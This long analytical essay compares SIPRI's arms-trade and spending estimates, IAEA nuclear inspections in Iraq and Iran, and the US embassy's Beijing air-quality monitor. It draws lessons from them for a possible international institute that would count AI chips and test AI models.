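SIPRI measures the arms trade by giving each type of weapon a trend-indicator value (TIV) rather than adding up the money paid, because governments often keep prices secret, sell to allies at a discount or give weapons away. It bases TIVs on the known production costs of a core set of weapons, and values other weapons by comparing their size, performance, electronics and other characteristics with that set. A used weapon counts for 40% of a new one, or 66% if the supplier has significantly refurbished it.

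The table applies these rules to invented deliveries of 20 fighter aircraft, each worth 50 million TIV when new.

| Delivery of 20 fighters | Price paid | Value of each (million TIV) | Total (million TIV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, at full price | $2 billion | 50 | 1,000 |
| New, as a gift | Nothing | 50 | 1,000 |
| Used and refurbished | $600 million | 33 | 660 |
| Used, as they stand | $300 million | 20 | 400 |

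The gift counts as much as the sale because the recipient's air force gains the same aircraft. During the cold war, the Soviet Union armed allies on easy terms, so a tally of payments would have made it look like a minor supplier.

Like SIPRI's values, the H100-equivalent measures capacity rather than price, and a single number cannot reflect everything that makes a weapon or a chip useful. Few outsiders can also check the production costs behind SIPRI's values.

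One large delivery can distort a year's total, so SIPRI compares five-year periods. According to SIPRI, the volume of major arms transfers rose by 9.2% between 2016–20 and 2021–25, and exports from the United States, the largest supplier, rose by 27%.

### What Beijing says about the figures

That American lead is the SIPRI finding that suits Beijing best. Chinese state media often quote the institute on American arms exports and military budgets when they argue that Washington fuels conflicts. Even SIPRI's estimate of China's spending does Beijing little harm. It puts that spending at about 1.7% of national income in 2024, compared with 3.4% for the United States, which spent about three times as much in dollars. Beijing usually defends its budget as transparent and modest for the size of the economy, and SIPRI's estimate supports the claim of modesty, though it undermines the claim of transparency.

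Nuclear warhead counts are more sensitive, because China publishes no total. SIPRI's estimate rose from about 500 in January 2024 to at least 600 a year later. When a reporter raises such estimates, the foreign ministry usually neither accepts nor rejects the number. It replies that China keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum its security requires and does not join arms races.

The Pentagon had published almost the same figure in December 2024, reporting that China had passed 600 operational warheads by mid-2024. Beijing called that report prejudiced and accused Washington of exaggerating a Chinese threat to preserve American dominance. Its milder response to SIPRI may mean that it objects less to SIPRI than to the Pentagon as a source. But the Pentagon's report also covered Taiwan, corruption in the Chinese army and many other subjects, so Beijing had more to be angry about.

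The two warhead figures are not independent either. Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists in Washington are the main writers of SIPRI's nuclear estimates. For China, they draw on the Pentagon's reports as well as satellite images. A Chinese official could accept SIPRI's number without noticing that it is partly American, or could notice and discount it.

### The Russian translators

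Russian institutions have translated SIPRI's yearbook as well as quoting it. SIPRI lists a full Russian edition of every yearbook from 1993 to 2021, but none from Soviet times. The Institute of World Economy and International Relations (IMEMO), part of the Russian Academy of Sciences, worked on the translation. From the 1997 edition onwards, its specialists also wrote a supplement on arms control and Russian security.

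In *SIPRI Yearbook*, the Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC), a think tank that the Russian government helped to found, described the yearbook as among the world's "most reliable and well-known" sources. This praise is weak evidence, because RIAC was promoting a book it had helped to publish. RIAC's *SIPRI Yearbook 2011* is more telling. It names government officers among the intended readers and explains that people in national security did not always know enough English to read specialised work, which means that some Russian officials got their figures on the world's arsenals, including Russia's, from a Swedish foundation.

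The president of the Academy of Sciences and the senator Vladimir Lukin took part in sessions on the 2019 yearbook at IMEMO, according to the Andrei Sakharov Foundation's *SIPRI. IMEMO RAN*. IMEMO's director, Feodor Voitolovsky, was on SIPRI's board, according to a March 2022 copy of Wikipedia's *Stockholm International Peace Research Institute*. But no Russian appears on the boards of 2023 and later.

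The Russian edition covering 2016 replaced three chapters with short notes, according to Military Review's *Inconvenient questions for international security*, a Russian commentary. It kept the chapter on military spending. The three chapters dealt with peacebuilding, displacement and climate change, so the reason may have been length or cost rather than censorship.

The last full Russian edition, of the 2021 yearbook, came out after the invasion of Ukraine. SIPRI and IMEMO launched it on 3 November, apparently in 2022, the year of the accompanying supplement. That supplement, IMEMO's *Russia* (2022), analyses the start of the "special military operation", the Kremlin's term for the war. Sweden had applied to join NATO in May 2022, so neither the war nor the application ended the partnership at once.

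Russian law is a simpler explanation for the end of the series than Swedish foreign policy. Since March 2022 Russia has imprisoned people for spreading what it calls false information about its army. In the Chinese summary of the 2023 yearbook, SIPRI (2023) wrote that Russian forces had systematically attacked civilian targets and, if the UN's evidence proved true, had committed many war crimes. A Moscow publisher that printed those words in Russian would have risked prosecution, even if its staff trusted SIPRI's data.

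SIPRI has since given Russian readers a shorter text, the yearbook's summary, which it says it first published in Russian in 2023. Two years later, in *Translations of Yearbook summary, emerging technologies, Baltic security and more*, it described the translated summaries as part of its "efforts to counter disinformation". It thanked a Ukrainian partner there but named no Russian one. Anyone with an internet connection can read the summary, but it lacks the endorsement that IMEMO's name gave the old editions in Moscow, and a Russian official may well be offended by the remark about disinformation.

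The full Chinese translation continued after the invasion. SIPRI lists Chinese editions of the yearbook for 1999, 2002 to 2020, 2022 and 2023. The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, which is close to the foreign ministry, has translated the yearbook for a Beijing publisher. The list of Ukrainian editions also stops at 2023, so the lack of a newer Chinese edition doesn't necessarily mean that anyone in Beijing objected.

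Russian state media still report SIPRI's numbers. In 2026 the news agency TASS carried SIPRI's estimate that Russia's military spending had grown by 5.9% in 2025 to $190 billion, or 7.5% of national income. It also quoted a SIPRI researcher saying that the military's share of government spending had reached a record in Russia and Ukraine. This is unflattering to a government that wants to look able to afford a long war. TASS could have reported only the European total, which had risen by 14% to $864 billion, according to StratPost's *SIPRI*.

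### Sweden joins NATO

Sweden joined NATO in March 2024, so the government that appoints SIPRI's board and supplies the largest share of its income is now a treaty ally of the United States. SIPRI's statutes did not change, but a Russian or Chinese critic can now point to Sweden's NATO membership instead of arguing that it secretly leans west.

Such a critic could also point to SIPRI's own activities. In 2024 its staff briefed a NATO command in Virginia and the planning staff of the Swedish Defence Command. According to its annual report for that year, work with the United Nations and NATO strengthened the institute's impact. The Dutch, British and Irish embassies helped host its main security conference that autumn, which was about deterring threats to Europe.

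The bluntest public attack on SIPRI's independence came from the peace movement. Radio Free's *SIPRI's ongoing decay from peace to mainstream military security* (2025), a reposted polemic, calls it "extremely deceptive" for SIPRI to describe itself as independent, tells readers to look at its funding, and complains that it has drifted from peace research towards the outlook of its donors. Such a drift could affect which subjects SIPRI studies, but the polemic does not identify an error in SIPRI's figures.

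SIPRI mentions NATO several times in its review of 2025 but does not discuss Sweden's own accession. It defends its impartiality in general by pointing to its use of open sources and its international board. Taiwan's grant is known because SIPRI publishes the names of its donors. In 2024 it set up a unit to find a wider range of funders, partly to protect its independence. In September 2025 an Egyptian, Karim Haggag, succeeded a British director. These are sensible answers to concerns about who runs the institute, but the Swedish government still appoints the board.

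Experts from rival countries still attend SIPRI's meetings. In 2024 it brought together more than 35 people from China, Russia, the United States and the European Union for a two-day meeting on reducing cyber risks. TASS reported SIPRI's spending estimates two years after Sweden joined NATO. Membership has probably done little so far to reduce trust in SIPRI's data, perhaps because readers abroad had formed their opinion of it long before. It would reduce trust much more in a new Stockholm institute with no track record.

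### What an AI data institute could borrow

An institute that counted AI chips or tested models could copy SIPRI's published rules in its first year. Those rules are detailed enough that a reader who disagrees with SIPRI about counting the coast guard can subtract it, and a reader of a Chinese compute total should be able to do the same with rented or smuggled chips. When SIPRI changes a method, it also revises earlier years, and it warns users not to mix editions. China's official compute series has lacked that consistency, since its targets and totals have used different numerical precisions.

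IMEMO's supplement may be the most valuable thing to copy. SIPRI let IMEMO, a Russian state institute, translate its work and publish IMEMO's own views alongside, but kept control of the original numbers. An AI institute could offer a Chinese university the same terms, including a chapter of the university's own estimates. Readers in Beijing would then see the foreign figures in a book with a Chinese institution's name on it. They could also see where the Chinese specialists disagreed, which is more informative than a ministry not commenting at all.

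Publishing figures that embarrass every side is harder than promising to. SIPRI, which is based in Sweden, includes Sweden's Saab in its ranking of arms companies, along with Russia's Rostec and the American firms that dominate the list. An AI institute would need to be as willing to report a safety failure at a company that funds it, or a Chinese lead that its host government would rather not advertise. Readers would trust it to publish such findings only after it had done so several times.

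SIPRI's spending data go back to 1949 and its arms-transfer data to 1950, so users can compare the same kind of estimate across several wars and changes of government. Nvidia released the H100 only in 2022, so a series that starts with that chip has not had time to show whether the people who compile it keep to their rules when the results are awkward. The H100 will also soon be an odd unit of measurement.

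SIPRI also has better data to work with than an AI institute would. Most governments publish a defence budget, and many parliaments vote on one, whereas no law makes Huawei or OpenAI publish how many chips it uses. Unless companies disclosed more, an AI institute would have to guess, as SIPRI does about Chinese military research.

Money is a smaller obstacle than finding a host. SIPRI's income in 2024 was equivalent to about $10 million, and it had 49 research staff. In 1966 Sweden's government belonged to neither bloc and its parliament was willing to pay, and the country did not join NATO for almost another 58 years.

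## The IAEA: an inspectorate with members on every side

SIPRI has no inspectors, so it estimates whatever governments do not publish. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a Vienna-based organisation within the United Nations system, has inspectors with a legal right to enter nuclear plants in most of the world. The United States, China and Russia all sit on the board that oversees the inspectors. In the disputes over Iraq in 2003 and Iran since 2025, governments accepted many of the agency's measurements but still disagreed about what to do.

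### Treaty, inspectors and board

Governments founded the IAEA in 1957 to promote nuclear energy and check that nobody used it for military purposes. Most of its power to inspect comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Article III requires every treaty member without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards, as Carnegie Moscow Center's *Uncovering the Undeclared* (2017) explains. Safeguards are checks that a country has not diverted nuclear material from peaceful uses. Each country signs its own agreement with the agency, declares its material and sites, and lets inspectors verify the declaration.

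The NPT places no such duty on the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. They have volunteered some civilian sites for inspection, but the agency has never had to verify the arsenals of the rivals on its board.

The inspectors come from many countries and work for the agency, not for their governments. A country may refuse particular inspectors, and in 2023 Iran barred several of the most experienced. The agency analyses samples in its own laboratories near Vienna and in approved laboratories in member states. A few particles of uranium on a cotton swab can be enough to determine how highly it was enriched.

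The inspectors report to a director general, who reports to a Board of Governors of 35 governments. The board decides whether a country is in "non-compliance" with its safeguards agreement and whether to report it to the UN Security Council. Board members represent their governments and are not obliged to vote on the evidence alone.

### How inspectors account for uranium

Safeguards work much like an audit:

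material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 1,000 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships out 300 kg. It should have 900 kg left. If inspectors measure 897 kg, then 3 kg are missing. That means little if their measurements could be wrong by 5 kg, but a gap of 30 kg would need explaining. Between visits, the agency relies on cameras and seals to show that nobody has moved anything.

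An audit of declared material cannot find material that a country never declared. For about two decades the agency reported almost every year that it had found no diversion. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a complex they had been visiting. The agency has since put much more effort into finding undeclared activity.

### Iraq, 2003

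In November 2002 the Security Council sent inspectors back to Iraq with wider powers, while the American and British governments were arguing that Saddam Hussein had revived his nuclear programme. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Council that his staff had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites and found "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revival, according to the agency's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*.

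ElBaradei rejected two claims. One was the Bush administration's claim that Iraq wanted high-strength aluminium tubes for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Iraq said the tubes were for rockets. The inspectors collected design documents, purchase records and committee minutes, and traced the tubes' unusually strict specifications to measurements that Iraqi engineers had taken from imported rockets before 1987. They concluded that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges.

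The other claim was that Iraq had agreed to buy uranium from Niger. Several governments had given the agency documents that appeared to show this. The inspectors compared their format, contents and signatures with those of genuine letters from Niger's government and concluded, with the agreement of outside experts, that the documents were "not authentic".

The United States had passed on those documents only a month earlier. Four days after ElBaradei spoke, the CIA wrote in a secret memo, *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), that it did not dispute his conclusion and had expressed doubts when it handed the documents over. The memo, made public in 2019, is a rare record of what a government privately thought of an unwelcome finding. American officials conceded much less in public. Secretary of State Colin Powell repeated the claim about the tubes to the Security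 Council after ElBaradei had rejected it (Democracy Now!, 2003). On 16 March, four days before the invasion began, Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong and that the agency had a record of missing what Iraq was doing.

The agency had no say in the decision to go to war, so being right could not have stopped it. The American case also covered chemical and biological weapons, which another UN body was looking for. And a search that finds nothing has the least effect on those who are already sure. Suppose the inspectors would miss a hidden programme 30% of the time. After a clean report, a government that began 50% sure there was a hidden programme should be 23% sure, while one that began 90% sure should still be 73% sure.

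Cheney could point to 1991 as a reason to think the IAEA had a higher chance of missing something. A sceptic could also suspect ElBaradei's motives, because he plainly hoped to avoid a war. Like Kydd's peace-loving mediator, he had a reason to give whichever answer made conflict less likely.

After the invasion, American search teams found that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear programme. In 2005 Washington tried to deny ElBaradei a third term but gave up for lack of support. He and the agency won the Nobel Peace Prize that autumn. The agency had contradicted its largest contributor and been right, which is about the best evidence of impartiality such a body can offer. It is hard to show that this changed minds in Beijing or Moscow, because both had opposed the war. But in February 2006 both voted to report Iran to the Security Council, and both later supported sanctions. They would have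 found that harder to justify if they had thought the agency was inventing its findings.

### Iran, 2025 and 2026

On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in non-compliance because Iran had not fully explained, since 2019, nuclear material and activities at several undeclared locations. Nineteen governments voted for the resolution, which the United States, Britain, France and Germany had proposed. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, 11 abstained and two did not vote.

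Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day. The United States struck three of them on 22 June. The Saudi-owned newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported in *«الطاقة الذرية» قلقة من منشأة تخصيب مجهولة الموقع في أصفهان* (2026) that Iran had told the agency on 12 June about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and that inspectors had planned to visit it on the 13th, but they never got there.

Israel had prepared the attack for months, so the vote probably did not cause it. But Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, accused the director general, Rafael Grossi, of helping to bring about both the resolution and the strikes. During the bombing, Grossi said his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. Iran's foreign ministry replied that he was too late, because Western governments had already used his report, which it called biased, against Iran.

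Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency on 2 July 2025. Grossi answered that a country cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, according to the text of his November 2026 report on the Iranian news site Tabnak, *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). In September 2025, Grossi and Araghchi agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume. The board passed another resolution on 20 November, and the same day Iran declared the Cairo agreement over.

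The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. In June the IAEA's board demanded access to the sites and information about the uranium. On 9 September it voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Russia, China and Niger voted against. Russia and China then opposed holding a Council meeting on the subject. They lost that vote 11 to 2 and could not veto the meeting because the question was procedural, as Tabnak's *مخالفت روسیه و چین با برگزاری نشست شورای امنیت علیه ایران* (2026) reports. They can still veto any sanctions.

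By mid-November 2026 Iran had not let inspectors return to any of the sites bombed in June 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power reactor, though press accounts differ on how often. The agency did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material, and could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its uranium. Grossi proposed "gradual, technical steps" towards new inspections, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). Iran said inspections could not resume while the American military threat remained.

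### Measurements and judgements

The board's critics, including China, Russia and Iran, reject how it uses the agency's evidence but rarely dispute the numbers. Before the strikes, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from the 90% that weapons designers prefer. China and Russia do not appear to have challenged that figure, and Iran has had little reason to, since it had declared the material itself.

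| Matter | Who decides it | Response from Iran and its supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the declared stock before the strikes | Inspectors | No prominent objection |
| Uranium traces at undeclared places | Inspectors and laboratories | Iran disputes the explanation and has suggested sabotage |
| Nobody can verify the stock since June 2025 | Director general | Iran blames the attacks |
| Iran is in non-compliance | Board | Iran calls the finding unlawful, and China and Russia voted against it |
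| The Security Council should take up the case | Board | All three say the decision has no legal basis |

In a joint statement in September, Iran, China and Russia complained that the referral "risks politicizing what should fundamentally remain a technical matter". In a second statement two months later, they cited the director general's report as proof that Iran had allowed every scheduled inspection at Bushehr, according to Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of 'Unprovoked Aggression'*, which relays the statement from Iranian media. (Al-Manar belongs to Hezbollah, an ally of Iran.) The three governments relied on the agency's record at the same meeting where they opposed normal inspections elsewhere.

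Iran does not always keep to this distinction. Its mission in Vienna argued in November that Grossi had based his reports on resolutions that went beyond the board's powers, according to Tabnak's *Iran lashes out at IAEA BoG resolutions, rejects inspection*. In *New resolution and UNSC referral show IAEA continues to be weaponized* (2026), the state broadcaster Press TV accused Western powers of using nuclear oversight to put pressure on Iran. If a board decision requires the director general to write a report, a government that dislikes the decision can attack the report without finding an error in it.

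The board's record partly supports the complaint. In 2004 and 2005 inspectors reported undeclared nuclear work in South Korea and Egypt, both friendly to the United States, and the board did not send either case to the Security Council. Pierre Goldschmidt, who had run the agency's safeguards department, asked why in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*. One answer is that the cases were less serious than Iran's, but nobody had written down a threshold in advance, so an Iranian diplomat can say that the board invents one for each country.

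China's and Russia's votes are no more consistent. They helped to send Iran's file to the Security Council in 2006 and opposed sending it in 2026, when Iran was cooperating less. The bombing is one reason for the change, and their much worse relations with the United States are another. Their votes are therefore poor evidence of whether they believe the inspectors.

### Secrets from member states

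Inspectors usually need somebody to tell them where to look for undeclared sites. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, describes spy agencies and international inspectors as complementary, because the agencies are better at finding the first signs of cheating and the inspectors have the legitimacy to go to a site and confirm or disprove them.

A government that catches a rival breaking the rules gains by exposing it, but publishing the proof may also reveal how the government got it. The rival could then move the site, change its codes or arrest the informant. Leaving out the details protects the source but makes the accusation hard to believe, because the accuser has an obvious interest in making it. *Secrets in Global Governance*, a book by the American political scientists Carnegie and Carson, calls this the "disclosure dilemma".

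Telling only close allies doesn't solve the problem either. As Carnegie and Carson point out, Washington might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence on a nuclear programme but need the votes of Ghana and Estonia on the IAEA board. An international body that can keep secrets can solve this by taking the intelligence in confidence, checking it against other evidence or sending inspectors, and publishing only its conclusions.

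The table gives invented values to these gains and losses. Exposing a rival is worth 10 points, and losing the source subtracts 15. Using the agency preserves most of the benefit and reduces the expected loss to 4 points rather than zero, because the agency might still leak.

| Choice | The secret incriminates a rival | The secret incriminates an ally |
|---|---|---|
| Publish it | 10 − 15 = −5 | −10 − 15 = −25 |
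| Give it to the agency | 8 − 4 = 4 | −8 − 4 = −12 |
| Keep quiet | 0 | 0 |

When an agency can protect the government's sources, the government discloses what it knows about a rival, which it would otherwise have kept to itself. It stays quiet about its ally in every case. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson 2019) compared intelligence disclosures before and after the IAEA improved its protection of secrets, and found more sharing and fewer suspected nuclear facilities afterwards. The paper's theory predicts the increase in sharing. The fall in facilities is harder to attribute to secrecy, because the reforms followed the end of the cold war, when many other pressures on would-be nuclear powers also changed.

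The charge of bias comes from the right-hand column. Suppose three of a well-informed country's ten rivals are cheating, and so are three of its ten allies. The country sends the agency three accurate files, all on rivals. The agency can investigate each one fairly and still give the world a false picture of who cheats. Officials who publish only some of CAISI's tests create a similar problem, except that here the selection happens before the agency sees anything.

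Washington has held back such information. In 1978 it did not publish clear signs that Pakistan was misleading it about a secret weapons programme. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, by Carnegie and Carson, uses declassified documents to show that American leaders tended to hide a violation when they thought it was irreversible and might tempt other countries to follow. They did this partly to protect the treaty, but that would do little to reassure a country whose violations Washington did publicise.

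Intelligence from a country's enemy can advance an IAEA investigation, as it did in Iran. In 2018 Israeli agents stole an archive of Iran's past nuclear weapons work from a Tehran warehouse. The Cipher Brief notes that the archive confirmed the agency's suspicions and gave inspectors new leads. They took samples at several undeclared sites and found traces of processed uranium. Those findings led to the non-compliance vote of June 2025, a day before Israel attacked. The agency measured the uranium traces itself, so accepting them does not require trusting Israel. But Israel helped choose where the agency looked, and nobody has stolen a comparable archive from Israel, which has never joined the NPT.

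Earlier intelligence on Iran is more disputed. LobeLog's *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices*, a critical commentary, says that ElBaradei and some of his advisers had doubted the authenticity of documents describing Iranian weapons studies. By November 2011, under his successor, the same studies were central to an agency assessment that helped persuade European governments to adopt harsh sanctions. The commentary suggests the documents may have been forged but does not prove it, and the stolen archive later supported much of the agency's suspicion.

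Secrecy also makes such disputes hard to resolve, since Iran cannot fully examine evidence that the agency has promised to protect. *Intel Inside* (Hibbs, 2012) criticised the agency for changing its safeguards system over a decade without explaining the changes even to its own members. In the same period, Russia objected that safeguards based partly on intelligence could become a tool against particular countries. The agency's best answer is the case of the Niger documents, when it rejected false evidence that its most powerful member had supplied. It could demonstrate this only because the forgery came from outside the agency and it was free to say that the documents were forged.

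### An "IAEA for AI"

OpenAI's leaders suggested in May 2023 that the most advanced AI projects would eventually need something like the IAEA, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the idea a few weeks later. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency that would, like the IAEA, spread the benefits of a technology and check for misuse. It would begin with shared testing among the government AI institutes, then agree safeguards, and later try audits and inspections of data centres. A separate treaty would allow countries to import advanced chips only if the agency had certified their regulation.

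Belfield bases this on compute because it is physical, expensive and countable. He notes that each type of nuclear equipment under international export rules has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Regulators could require extra scrutiny for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Belfield concedes that compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, and that governments use it because they often learn of dangerous abilities only after training.

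The nuclear audit would work rather well for chips. If a data centre had 100,000 chips, received 20,000 and scrapped 5,000, inspectors should find 115,000. They can count chips exactly, unlike kilograms of uranium in a pipe. An honest starting count is harder to get, because nobody would declare smuggled chips, and a different government would have to admit inspectors to check the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

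An inspector cannot tell what chips are computing by counting them. Belfield discusses usage reports and a proposal to send randomly chosen chips a coded challenge that a busy chip would fail to answer in time. This might reveal a hidden training run without exposing its contents, but it would not show what the finished model could do.

Nuclear inspectors can also convert their measurements into a rough number of possible bombs. The IAEA uses 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, as a rough threshold for one bomb when the uranium is highly enriched. Iran's 440.9 kg contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs after further enrichment. That conversion hardly changes from year to year, but an AI threshold would become outdated quickly. If training became three times as efficient every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take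 about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later, well under the limit.

AI capability has no agreed unit of measurement. The gap that CAISI measured between V4 and GPT-5.5 depended on how the tests were weighted. A new release can overturn a comparison within weeks, and a company can improve an existing model with better software around it. An audit also cannot track a model's weights as it can track uranium, because copying a model leaves the original in place and nothing would be missing.

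The greatest difference is political, because the NPT's inspections apply to countries that promised not to build nuclear weapons, while the great powers that wrote the rules kept theirs. A useful AI agency would have to inspect the United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced models, and the IAEA's history offers little evidence that either would agree. Belfield's chip treaty would be even harder for China to accept because it builds on American export controls and his paper also explores a US-led project to train the most powerful models. He leaves agreements with adversaries to that project's last phase.

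Losing access would also hurt an AI agency sooner than it hurt the IAEA. In June 2025 the IAEA could state Iran's stock to a tenth of a kilogram, and 17 months later it could not say where the uranium was. The old figure still set a limit on how much highly enriched uranium had existed at the time, but a 17-month-old measurement of a country's best AI model would be almost useless for judging its current one. The network that monitors for nuclear tests avoids part of this problem, because it can detect an explosion without access to the country responsible.

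An international body might be more useful for evidence that companies are unwilling to publish. Carnegie and Carson apply the disclosure dilemma to commercial secrets as well as intelligence, and the dispute over distillation is a close example. If American companies published their records of who queried their models, they might expose customers and reveal how they detect abuse. A body that both governments trusted could examine the records in confidence, ask the accused Chinese companies for theirs, and publish a finding on each allegation. The body would need very good security. One official at an international organisation told Carnegie and Carson that its members expect a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of its systems.

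## The US embassy's air monitor in Beijing

In 2008, American diplomats in Beijing installed an air monitor on the embassy roof and posted its readings online. They could do this without the Chinese government's cooperation, whereas IAEA inspectors can measure a country's uranium only if its government lets them in. The Chinese government tried to stop the diplomats, then built a network that published the same kind of measurement, but it never endorsed the American readings.

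### What the embassy published

The monitor measured PM2.5, particles less than 2.5 micrometres across, which are small enough to enter the lungs and bloodstream. Every hour the embassy posted the concentration on Twitter, with an index value and a rating from the US Environmental Protection Agency's scale, such as "unhealthy". In November 2010 the reading was so high that the account called the air "Crazy Bad", according to CBS News' *State Department suspends reporting air quality levels staff and families relied on*. *Air Pollution in Major Chinese Cities* reports that American consulates in Shanghai, Guangzhou, Chengdu and Shenyang had monitors by 2013.

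The embassy said the readings were for Americans living in the city. Its own staff used them to decide when to keep their children indoors, so it had a reason to get them right. A suspicious Chinese official could have objected that the State Department pays diplomats extra for living in unpleasant places, which gave the staff a reason to want bad readings. But the department ran the monitors and also paid the allowance, so it had a reason not to exaggerate the pollution.

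### Why the ratings disagreed

The embassy often rated the air as unhealthy on days when the city called it good. Much of the difference came from what each side measured. Until 2012 the official index covered sulphur dioxide, nitrogen dioxide and PM10, which includes all particles up to 10 micrometres across, but did not measure PM2.5 separately. If a cubic metre of air held 140 micrograms of PM10, of which 100 were PM2.5, the official index would have been 95, which counted as good, while the American index would have been above 170, or "unhealthy".

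The two sides also averaged differently. The city published one figure a day, averaged over several stations, while the embassy rated the air every hour at a single site. If PM2.5 was 300 micrograms for six hours and 60 for the other 18, the embassy would have reported six "hazardous" hours. The day's average would have been 120, which is only "unhealthy" on the American scale.

China added PM2.5 to its air quality standard in 2012, but its new index had more lenient thresholds for moderately polluted air than the American index. The table applies the Chinese index and the 2013 American index to the same daily averages.

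| PM2.5 (micrograms per cubic metre) | Chinese index and rating | American index and rating |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 29, excellent | 68, moderate |
| 50 | 69, good | 137, unhealthy for sensitive groups |
| 70 | 94, good | 158, unhealthy |
| 200 | 250, heavily polluted | 250, very unhealthy |

China's lenient limit for good air, 75 micrograms, was the first interim target that the World Health Organization had suggested for heavily polluted countries, not a number China invented to flatter itself. The American and Chinese scales also converge as the air gets worse. A press photograph from 26 February 2014, which CBS News reproduces, shows the embassy's index at 551 and the Chinese government's at 484, both far into the worst category.

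### Checking the official figures

Some of the gap probably came from manipulated official data. Thomas Stoerk (2016), in *Statistical corruption in Beijing's air quality data has likely ended in 2012*, compared official and embassy figures for 2008 to 2013. The city judged its officials partly by the number of "blue sky days", days when the pollution index was 100 or lower. Stoerk found suspiciously many official readings just below that threshold and few just above it. The embassy's data did not show this pattern.

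Stoerk also tested the data against Benford's law, which describes how often each first digit appears in many natural measurements. The first digit is 1 about 30% of the time and 9 less than 5% of the time, and people who make up numbers rarely reproduce this pattern. The official data fitted the law poorly until the end of 2012 and closely from 2013. The embassy's data fitted equally well throughout, so a change in the air is unlikely to explain the improvement.

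The improvement coincided with a change in how China collected the data. New automatic stations sent their readings straight to the central government, which made it harder for local officials to alter them. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) examined 654 stations around the day each one became automatic. Reported PM10 immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. Actual pollution would not have risen that much just as the stations were automated, so the earlier reports must have been about a quarter too low.

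The embassy and consulates then provided an outside check on the new system. *PM2.5 data reliability, consistency, and air quality assessment in five Chinese cities* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2016) compared the American monitors with the nearest Chinese stations over three years from January 2013. The two sources gave highly consistent assessments of the air in all five cities. Those cities are all large and closely watched, so the comparison is weaker evidence about a provincial steel town.

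### Beijing's objections

According to an American diplomatic cable that WikiLeaks later released, China's foreign ministry complained privately in 2009 that the embassy's readings confused the public and asked the embassy to limit access to them. In June 2012 Wu Xiaoqing, a deputy environment minister, said publicly that foreign missions that published such data went against the spirit of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations. ChinaFile's *Hot Air?* (2012) quotes him as saying that monitoring air quality and releasing the results "are up to the government". A foreign ministry spokesman added that embassies could collect the information for their own staff but should not release it to others.

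Officials also attacked the science, according to The Independent's *Trump shuts down worldwide air quality monitoring program*. They were right that a single rooftop monitor cannot represent a city of about 20 million people. But Wu mainly questioned the legitimacy of Americans publishing the data at all, and that objection would have applied even if the readings had been perfect.

The timing supports this. Beijing's city government began publishing hourly PM2.5 readings from one station in January 2012, and China added PM2.5 to its national standard in February. When Wu spoke in June, the government was preparing to publish the same measurement it wanted the embassy to stop publishing. In January 2013, 74 Chinese cities began releasing hourly readings.

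Beijing did not become more tolerant of the embassy's data after the government began publishing its own. In 2014 the authorities barred a popular app from showing American readings before a summit that President Obama attended, according to eNCA's *US embassies end pollution data popular in China and India*.

By 2021 the embassy's data was much less embarrassing to the Chinese government. That June the embassy posted about ozone on Weibo, a Chinese social media site, and users mocked the post. One of the most popular replies was about the police killing of George Floyd. The Street Journal's *US embassy post on ozone pollution in Beijing draws torrents of mockery* (2021), a repost of a Global Times article, claims that many people now think American information is unreliable. But the article does not dispute the embassy's ozone reading, and it lists ozone among the government's own targets.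 It also boasts that PM2.5, which the official index once left out, more than halved in Beijing between 2015 and 2020.

### How much credit the embassy deserves

The same article gives the embassy some credit, saying that many people welcomed its PM2.5 posts in 2011 and that the Chinese authorities "soon added" the pollutant to their monitoring. This concession deserves more weight than similar claims by American officials, because a state newspaper had no obvious reason to make it in an article about America's lost credibility. Erica Thomas, who helped run the State Department's monitors, told Feng (2025), in *State Department says it will stop publishing global air pollution data*, that Chinese people may have resented the Americans politically but "they had to breathe the air".

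The sequence of drafts also suggests that the embassy's readings influenced the new standard. The environment ministry's 2010 draft left out PM2.5. In the autumn of 2011, well-known Chinese users of Weibo spread the embassy's readings and campaigned for an official figure, and the ministry's next draft, that November, included PM2.5.

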